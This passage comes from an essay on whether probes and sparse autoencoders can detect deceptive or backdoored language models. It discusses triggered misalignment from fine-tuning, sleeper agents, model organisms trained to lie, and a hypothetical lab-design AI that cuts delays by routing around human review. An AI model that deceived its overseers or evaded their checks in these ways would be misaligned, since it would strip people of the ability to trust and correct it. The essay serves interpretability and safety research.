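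The cues were also hard to predict. In another experiment, Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 on answers that matched Hitler's biography, with an instruction to adopt an unexpected character when role-playing. The trained models almost never gave their name as Hitler without a system prompt, but did so nearly every time with the training instruction. Some also did so when instructed never to adopt an unexpected character, so the trigger was evidently something about the prompt's wording or form rather than its meaning.

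These results show that the triggers can be rare, but not that the mechanism behind the misbehavior is rare. The main experiments used GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, trained through OpenAI's interface, which does not expose activations, so they cannot show whether the triggered answers depend on the same direction as ordinary emergent misalignment. The insecure-code results also held in DeepSeek-V3.1, whose weights are public, so researchers could test this there. They could compute a misalignment direction in a copy that misbehaves with or without the trigger, then measure the component of the activations along that direction in a copy that misbehaves only with the trigger. A large component would put these models in the second row of the four-case table, and a component near zero would put them in the fourth.

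### Whether planted faults are easier to read

All of these faults came from fine-tuning on examples that researchers had selected. Anthropic warned in 2024 that the large signal in its sleeper agents might be an artefact of planting the fault. The training set contained many examples that differed in one simple cue and required opposite behaviour, and a network can fit such data by making that cue dominate its activations. A deceptive tendency that developed over ordinary training might depend on many weak considerations and have no such signal. The success of probes on model organisms would then overstate what they can do.

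The bias can also run the other way, because a planted fault may not involve a lie at all. Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026) point out in *Did you lie?* that a model trained to say that the sky is green might come to believe it, or might learn the reply as a reflex with no sense that it is false. A lie probe should find nothing in either case. Their survey of seven families of existing model organisms found little evidence that most held the beliefs they were supposed to be lying about.

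They therefore trained 13 organisms whose beliefs were visible in their written reasoning. One had learned that its user was female and used feminine forms when translating a sentence into French, but it denied knowing the user's gender when asked. Two activation probes and a classifier that used the probabilities of the model's answers had median balanced accuracies of 0.81 to 0.85 on lies that models were prompted to tell. On the 13 organisms, whose lies came from training instead, the medians fell to between 0.50 and 0.65, where 0.50 is chance.

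That failure was partly due to the probes. Hollinsworth and colleagues tested seven of the same organisms and the Bird Labs model, and their larger probes reached AUROCs of 0.90 or more on five of the eight. The lowest AUROC, 0.63, was for a model that deliberately does badly at mathematics. It rose to 0.93 when the conversation included an example of the model doing so, which is consistent with the idea that the model did not otherwise represent its denial as false.

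Cooney and colleagues also identify a circularity that better probes can't remove. To use a lie as a test case, researchers must first establish that the model believes otherwise, which is itself a form of lie detection. Every verified example is therefore a lie that left detectable evidence, in this case in the written reasoning. The best-hidden lies can't enter the test set, so probes probably perform worse on them than on the test set.

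One reply to the objection is to test probes on falsehoods that nobody planted for research. Models developed in China sometimes give false answers to politically sensitive questions. Hollinsworth and colleagues collected false and truthful answers to 90 such questions from the same models, and all their probes had AUROCs of at least 0.98 on every model but the smallest. This shows that a probe can detect some faults that no researcher made detectable. But the comparison left out answers that the judging model was unsure about, which makes the task easier. The falsehoods are also common on a known set of topics, so they provide evidence about the first and third rows of the table and little about the other two.

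Anthropic's more theoretical reply was that it may be very hard for a model to act deceptively without "thinking" about deception. If so, deceptive and honest routes to the same output should produce different activations, even when nobody planted the deception. Anthropic presented this as a hope and an open question.

### Features that sparse autoencoders miss

Researchers who don't know a trigger could instead search the model's features for anything that looks like deception. Sparse autoencoders can help them do this, but they are least reliable for rare features.

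An autoencoder learns latents that reconstruct the activations with as little squared error as possible. If a feature has a strength of 10 and is active on 1 input in 10, leaving it out adds an average squared error of 10 per input. If it is active on 1 input in 1,000, leaving it out adds only 0.1. An autoencoder with a limited number of latents therefore reduces error more by using them for common features. Rare features are also slower to learn. According to *Inference and learning in sparse autoencoders as natural gradient flow* (2026), the average update to an isolated latent's direction shrinks in proportion to how often the feature is active.

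Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, tested autoencoders on artificial activations built from 3,200 known features, whose frequencies ranged from about 1 in 16 inputs to 1 in 300,000. Each autoencoder had exactly one latent per feature. All four types explained 71 per cent of the variation, but three recovered only 7 to 9 per cent of the features, and the best recovered 43 per cent. Nearly all of the recovered features were among the most frequent. Rarity was not the only problem, because the same three types recovered almost nothing in a second test where all features were equally common.

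Claude 3 Sonnet could list every London borough, but researchers found latents for only about 60 per cent of them in an autoencoder with 34 million latents. The model may represent the others through combinations of latents. Even so, it would have been wrong to conclude from a missing latent that the model did not know the borough.

Larger autoencoders capture rarer features, but they may never capture everything. *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders* (Engels, Smith and Tegmark, 2024) studied the part of the activation that autoencoders fail to reconstruct in Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1 models. A linear function of the activation could predict about half of this error. In the middle layers of the Gemma models, the remainder stayed roughly constant as autoencoders of the same sparsity grew. What this remainder represents is unknown, but it seemed to contain fewer features that a larger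 autoencoder would learn, and it still affected the model's predictions in proportion to its size.

*Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* reports that training an autoencoder on text chosen to contain more of a rare concept also helps. But choosing the text requires already knowing the concept, which was the original difficulty. Linear probes and differences in means use the whole activation, including whatever an autoencoder would leave out, but they find only what their examples contain.

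### The case for shared machinery

There are reasons to doubt that a model would develop separate machinery for rare deception. To deceive someone competently, it has to predict what the person will believe, keep its story consistent, and plan several steps ahead. These abilities are complicated, and a model trained on human text already needs them for other purposes, so it would be wasteful to learn them again for use on 1 prompt in 1,000.

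Training also makes such duplication unlikely. A part of the network that acts on 1 prompt in 1,000 gets feedback from only that prompt, so it learns slowly, much as an autoencoder is slow to learn rare features. Common training methods rescale their updates, which reduces this disadvantage. Learning a small switch that redirects existing abilities takes far fewer examples than learning a new planner. The sleeper agent is consistent with this. It presumably used what it already knew about security flaws, and the new part only had to connect that knowledge to the year.

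It would be a mistake to infer from this that a monitor could watch the shared machinery.

A model uses the same abilities when it anticipates a pupil's misunderstanding, writes a novel with a dishonest narrator, or reviews code for security flaws. A monitor that flagged all planning about other people's beliefs would therefore flag much honest work. The second row of the table applies only if the model has a narrower shared signal that is present when it uses these abilities to deceive and absent when it doesn't. The argument from efficiency gives good reason to expect the abilities to be shared, but much less reason to expect such a signal.

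The switch itself might be tiny, and it could write along its own direction for a layer or two before the common machinery takes over. A direction computed from other kinds of deception would miss it in those layers.

### Deception without a dedicated part

Some alignment researchers go further and argue that deception may not need any dedicated part, because deceptiveness is not a property of individual thoughts. On this view, if misleading people would help a system reach its goal, that is a fact about the world, and a system that is good at exploiting useful facts may exploit this one without ever representing it as deception.

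In one illustration, an AI designs biology experiments and sends instructions to a laboratory. Its developers have trained it to drop any line of thought about deceiving its operators. The AI notices that some instructions lead to long delays. This happens because people are reviewing the instructions, but the AI treats the delays as a technical obstacle. It restates the problem in an abstract form that it also uses for strategy games and network routing, and finds a plan with shorter delays. The plan works because people check it less carefully. Each step uses a general technique that is useful elsewhere, and no step is deceptive by itself.

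This possibility does not fit any row of the table because it involves a rare combination of common components. Ablating one component might stop the behaviour, but it would also damage the model's ordinary reasoning. The experiment would not reveal a deception mechanism, because none would exist.

The illustration is hypothetical, and the argument's proponents accept that its details are implausible. It also works best when the system can succeed without modelling its operators. A system that had to mislead people repeatedly in conversation would probably need to keep track of what they believed and how that differed from the truth. If asked why it had chosen its plan, the AI in the story could truthfully say that the plan reduced delays, which would alert a careful operator. Giving a false reason instead would be an ordinary lie of the kind that existing probes target.

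But the harm may come before anyone asks. Hollinsworth and colleagues designed their probes to detect statements that a model believes to be false, and they explicitly excluded deceptive intent and misleading truths. A plan that contains no false statement is therefore outside the probes' scope.

The disagreement is partly empirical. Anthropic hopes that effective deception requires a model to represent the deception in some form, while the opposing argument is that general problem-solving can be enough. Researchers could train agents on tasks where misleading a simulated overseer happens to increase their reward, without giving them any examples of deception, and then check whether the agents' activations track the overseer's false belief when the behaviour appears. If the activations did track it, researchers would have a signal to look for in other tasks. If agents misled the overseer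 just as well without any such signal, researchers searching for a deception direction might find nothing because it might not exist.
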